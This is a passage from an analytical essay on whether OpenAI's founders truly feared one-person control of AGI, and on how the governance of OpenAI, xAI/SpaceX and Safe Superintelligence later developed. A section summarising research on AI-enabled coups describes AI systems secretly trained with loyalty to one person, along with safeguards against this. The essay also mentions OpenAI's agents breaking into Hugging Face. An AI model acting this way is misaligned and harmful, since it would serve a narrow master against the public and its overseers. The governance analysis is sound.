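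They had also raised the objection before September, when Zilis's notes of 28 August recorded the same demand that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. So they did not invent it in September to get out of a deal. Brockman's question about a "glorious leader" shows that Musk's power bothered him in private too. But the part of the journal the judge quoted is about "our ability to choose", which sounds more like dislike of a future boss than fear for humanity. The quotation omits some lines, which may or may not mention the wider danger.

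Musk and his lawyers think the talk of dictatorship hid a wish for money. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that at the trial they tried to show that Altman and Brockman were intent on personal profit. Brockman's journal is their best evidence. In the email, he and Sutskever told Musk that they would do "whatever it takes to work with you", but in the same month Brockman wrote in his journal of a chance to get free of him. If Brockman already wanted to escape, he was willing to lose Musk's money partly for that reason, and the email is weaker proof of fear than it first appears.

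But the email was a bad bargaining move. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their shares, admitted that money had influenced them, and questioned the motives of Altman, the only candidate for chief executive besides Musk. They did not ask for a larger stake or propose terms. People negotiating for a fortune would probably have used the competition between Musk and Altman to get a better deal.

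The bargaining explanation fits Altman's words better. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that Altman echoed Musk's language about AI to win him over. She writes that Altman also persuaded Brockman in 2017 that Musk would be a dangerous choice as chief executive, and that Brockman then persuaded Sutskever. If she is right, the case against Musk came partly from his rival for the job. That case could still have been sound, and Brockman and Sutskever could have believed it. Altman had written publicly about the dangers of AI before he approached Musk, so he did not take up the subject only to please Musk.

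Some people who discussed the emails online in 2024 suspected that men like Musk and Altman were driven by ambition that felt to them like duty. Such men want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they would do it better than anyone else. In the commenters' view, they would have found a reason to distrust whoever was ahead, and if Larry Page had never insulted Musk, Musk would have found some other complaint about Google. The best evidence for this view is that the founders' remedies for concentrated power tended to give them more of it. Musk wanted control of the company, Altman wanted to be chief executive, and Sutskever wanted an overwhelming advantage in hardware. In November 2017 Brockman noted with some anxiety that they had "this great position of power" and could quickly lose it.

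Sutskever and Brockman applied much the same explanation to Musk when they predicted that he would keep control despite his intentions. The sacrifices behind the founders' words are a poor test here, because an ambitious man who thinks he is doing his duty may feel real fear and give up a lot. A better test is whether he would let somebody else overrule him. Sutskever and Brockman offered to make themselves easy to fire, but Musk ended the talks before anybody could hold them to it.

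The explanations can all be partly true, and they fit the four men differently. Sutskever's fear looks the most sincere, but none of his private notes are public, so he hasn't faced the scrutiny Brockman has. Brockman seems to have both feared Musk's control and wanted a great deal of money. Musk's alarm about Google was probably real, since he kept it up for years and backed it with his own money, but he repeatedly concluded that he should be in charge. The documents are inconclusive about what Altman believed. He risked little with what he published in those years, and he preferred to discuss some of the most sensitive subjects in person.

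## Did the founders' later choices fit the fear of one-person control?

After Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, all four founders had chances to show whether they would let others overrule them. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had objected to any company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. By that standard, a leader's good character isn't enough; somebody must also be able to stop him if he changes.

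### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever announced a structure that may have been the alternative they had failed to describe to Musk. OpenAI would raise money through a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own any returns above that. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own returns.

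Three of the board's eight members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five did not, and they could outvote the founders, which outsiders could not have done under Altman's 2015 plan. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

On paper, this arrangement passes the 2017 test, because no founder could fill the board with his own appointees or block his own dismissal. But shareholders and the public could not vote the directors out, so a small group would still have controlled AGI.

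Some of the outsiders were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI listed Zilis among them, and according to KTVU, Brockman testified that she had told him her relationship with Musk was platonic. When news of their children came out, some directors wanted her to leave, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them to let her stay.

### The five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Brockman resigned that day.

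Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). His document was 52 pages long. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever had long discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

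Musk's lawyer told Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman said he was not aware of an accusation in those words. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust with the board but denied trying to deceive it.

The directors complained about Altman's honesty and did not accuse him of seeking a dictatorship. The two problems are related, though, because a board cannot overrule decisions it doesn't know about. Sutskever's action also fits the doubts about Altman's motives that he and Brockman had expressed in 2017. Brockman, however, took Altman's side this time.

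The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued their work there. The crisis also threatened a sale in which many employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. Altman returned after five days. Sutskever, who had also signed the letter, said he regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

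In 2017, Musk and his partners disagreed about how effective a threat to leave would be. In 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave, but they did it to protect the chief executive.

That is a serious failure of the 2019 structure, though it does not make Altman a dictator. He won because hundreds of people chose to support him, and he still needed them to build anything. He would need them much less if AI could do their work.

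### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's first formal proposal, that December, would have left the nonprofit running charitable projects while a separate company ran the business. This would have taken control from the only body whose legal duty was to the mission instead of to investors. It would not necessarily have put one man in charge, since shareholders would have had votes.

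The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits OpenAI's change of plan to pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". None of the founders' early plans gave any official outside OpenAI a role in choosing or restraining its leaders.

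OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, through a special class of shares. It can give up those shares if its own board agrees.
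- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, but the agreement gives the attorney general no automatic veto.

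The Foundation's control of the company depends on the independence of its directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all but Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A Foundation director who thought the company's board had failed would therefore have to ask nearly the same people to replace it.

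Shareholders can remove directors too. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, explains that this takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about nine-tenths of the votes held by all the other owners, including Microsoft, so Microsoft could block it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for any director who was removed. Shareholders could therefore put pressure on a director who put safety before profit, but they could not easily take control of the board.

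The Foundation's loss of its special right to govern AGI is more closely connected to the founders' fear. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit's special rights over AGI are now limited to approving safety decisions and choosing directors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, although the dismissal did not last. Kolter has since testified that his committee twice formally asked to delay a model and met no resistance.

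Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed that testimony but found other reasons for doubt. By September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive and apparently no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreements required it to name, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its own board, and it had not yet done so. The group also could not tell whether the safety committee knew about the security failures that preceded the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. A committee of part-time directors might have all the power it needs but learn about a problem too late to act.

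### Musk's companies

When Musk founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023, he could have adopted the limits his partners had wanted in 2017, but he did not. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its first sale of shares to the public, describes both purchases as deals between companies under common control, meaning Musk's. The public would get Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk would have about 82.4% of all votes after the sale, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*.

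The rules also allow only Class B shareholders to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls their votes. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which fund overseers objected that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk could lose his position only by voting against himself.

This is far more control than the four seats out of seven that Musk's 2017 plan would have given him at the start. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk also suggested taking 90% of the equity at first, then settled for a smaller majority.

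Musk defended the 2017 plan by saying that new investors would dilute his stake. At SpaceX, dilution would reduce his control much less. If he owned only 14% of the shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else held Class A, he would still have about 62% of the votes and elect most of the board.

Musk can reply that many founders keep control this way, as Page and Brin do at Google's parent company, and that investors who dislike the terms don't have to buy SpaceX shares. One man's control of an AI company also doesn't make him a dictator unless its AI gives him a decisive lead. But Page's voting power was one reason the founders feared Google, and they wanted safeguards before anyone had such a lead.

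Musk's conduct fits his own theory of the danger better than it fits his partners'. In 2017 he seemed to care most about who was in charge, and he similarly testified at the trial that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI is "a very big danger for the whole world". He could believe this and still keep 82.4% of the votes if he trusted himself. He also admitted under questioning that for-profit AI companies create a safety risk, and that xAI is one of them.

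In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors that made an unsolicited offer for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. Bloomberg puts the offer at $97 billion. OpenAI's board rejected it within days. If it had succeeded, Musk would have controlled both xAI and OpenAI, where Sutskever and Brockman had refused to give him control.

But Musk may not have expected to win. In January, the press had reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion in exchange for giving up control. Musk's public offer of more than three times that amount made the price look too low, and would have made the restructuring harder to complete. His lawyers also told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI remained a charity. So the offer could have been an attempt to take control, to stop Altman, or both.

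### Sutskever's company

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had valued the company at $32 billion. Gross left that summer and Sutskever became chief executive.

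The company does not appear to have published who sits on its board, how votes are divided or who could dismiss Sutskever. Small private companies seldom publish such details, but Sutskever once told Musk that good intentions weren't enough, and outsiders have to rely on his. A promise to ignore commercial pressure doesn't do much to address the fear of one-person control, because a dictator could also ignore that pressure.

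Sutskever still worries about power. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he was unsure how. At the trial he said, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as ABC7 News reported. This seems to conflict with his 2017 argument that the right structure could prevent a dictatorship, though he may only have meant that a charity can pursue its mission through a business. He also estimated that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason to think the business was compatible with the mission.

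| Arrangement | Who could remove the leader? | Could one person keep control by choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's plan, September 2017 | A board on which he appointed four of seven | Yes, at least at first |
| OpenAI, 2019–2023 | A board with an outside majority at the start | No in law, but the board could not make its decision last |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Directors chosen by the Foundation, most of whom sit on both boards | No in law, and nobody has tested it |
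| SpaceX, including xAI, 2026 | Musk, through his Class B votes | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Unknown |

### What Altman said in 2026

Altman still describes the danger in the language of 2015. In a blog post of April 2026, he wrote that the only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". Musk had used the same ring from Tolkien to describe DeepMind. The Decoder quotes the two methods Altman proposed, empowering individuals and keeping the democratic system in control. He said OpenAI wanted a voice, "but not to have all the power".

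Altman also told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, he thought fear of AI escaping human control could help cause this. He presumably meant that frightened people might agree to let a few supposedly responsible organisations control it. This is a good point, and it applies to the case for OpenAI in 2015, when Altman wanted a trustworthy laboratory to build AGI before Google did.

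Broad access to OpenAI's products would not meet the 2017 test, because the company could still set the rules, keep the best version for itself and cut users off. OpenAI has written that a good future can't be one where "a small number of institutions control most of the capability", but it is one of those institutions.

Democratic control would be a real check because a government can overrule a company. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objects that OpenAI has fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI, citing its lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. A company can oppose a badly written bill and still accept democratic government, but Altman's promise would be easier to believe if OpenAI had supported a strong law that limited its own leaders.

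### Control without employees

The founders argued mostly about votes, but an AI company's leader might be able to take power without winning a vote. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and staff, who can refuse. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader can replace the people with systems that obey.

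They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI workers that are loyal to them personally. Someone inside a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty could carry over into military or government systems built on it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The overwhelming hardware advantage that Sutskever hoped for in 2017 would have made the third easier, whatever he meant to do with it.

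Their safeguards are therefore mostly about whom the AI obeys and who can use it. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company orders it, and should let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with a model. Companies should tell others how capable their systems are and how they use them internally, and several independent groups should have access to the strongest capabilities.

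OpenAI's safety committee covers some of this. It oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and its chairman gets the same safety information as the company's directors. But its clearest power is to halt a release, and a chief executive planning a coup would not want to release the model. The bylaws Altman proposed in 2015 had the same gap.

OpenAI's written safety rules cover internal use of its models unevenly. According to Not For Private Gain, its Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to comply with new laws applies largely to models it deploys externally. Only the second, weaker framework carries legal penalties. At SpaceX, Musk's voting control makes independent checks on internal use more important, because any director who objected could lose their seat.

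### Did they have a choice?

The founders' best defence is that a charity could not raise enough money to build AGI. In 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars and said it knew of no suitable existing legal structure. Altman told the jury that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyer answered that Stanford had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that he could not have got well over $200 billion into a nonprofit any other way. The Foundation's assets are now worth roughly $200 billion.

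Altman is probably right about the money. Even if OpenAI raised donations as fast as Stanford does, it would need more than sixty years to reach $200 billion. Investors also had some power over OpenAI's structure, since SoftBank could have cut its 2025 investment if the company had failed to restructure by the end of that year.

But the need for capital explains why investors should get a return better than it explains who should be in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 under rules that capped its profits and left the nonprofit in control. In the 2025 talks, OpenAI accepted more oversight than it had first offered and still completed its restructuring. Musk has even less of an excuse, because founders usually give up control to raise money, and SpaceX's share structure was designed to let him raise it without losing any.

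Competition is a stronger excuse, because Google might have won if OpenAI had stopped to design a perfect board. Musk and Sutskever could each have said the same about OpenAI when they started their own companies. Each new laboratory gave the others another reason to hurry. But the founders' quarrels also left the world with several laboratories, when they had feared there would be only one. That is closer to the balance among many AIs they wanted in 2015 than anything they agreed on.

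### How much later conduct can prove

Musk could have sincerely feared a dictatorship in 2017 and still like being in charge in 2026, so his keeping 82.4% of the votes doesn't prove that he never feared one-person control. Sutskever and Brockman predicted something like this about him. If they were right, his later conduct is evidence that their fear was reasonable, but it is little help in judging whether his own was sincere.

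If a founder held on to control years later, that is only weak evidence that his fear was fake, because most successful founders like to stay in charge. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking the fear was equally likely to be real or fake. She guesses that 60% of founders with a real fear would still hold on to control, because of money, rivalry or faith in themselves, and that 90% of founders with a fake fear would. Learning that the founder held on to control should then lower her confidence that his fear was real from 50% to 40%.

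Choices in which a founder gave up power are better evidence, especially if he made them soon after 2017. In 2019 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted a board on which outsiders could outvote them, before OpenAI had a famous product or any of them had billions of dollars at stake in it. Four years later the board fired Altman. The three might have accepted this arrangement to reassure donors, or because they expected the outsiders to be friendly, but people who cared only about keeping control would probably have written different rules.
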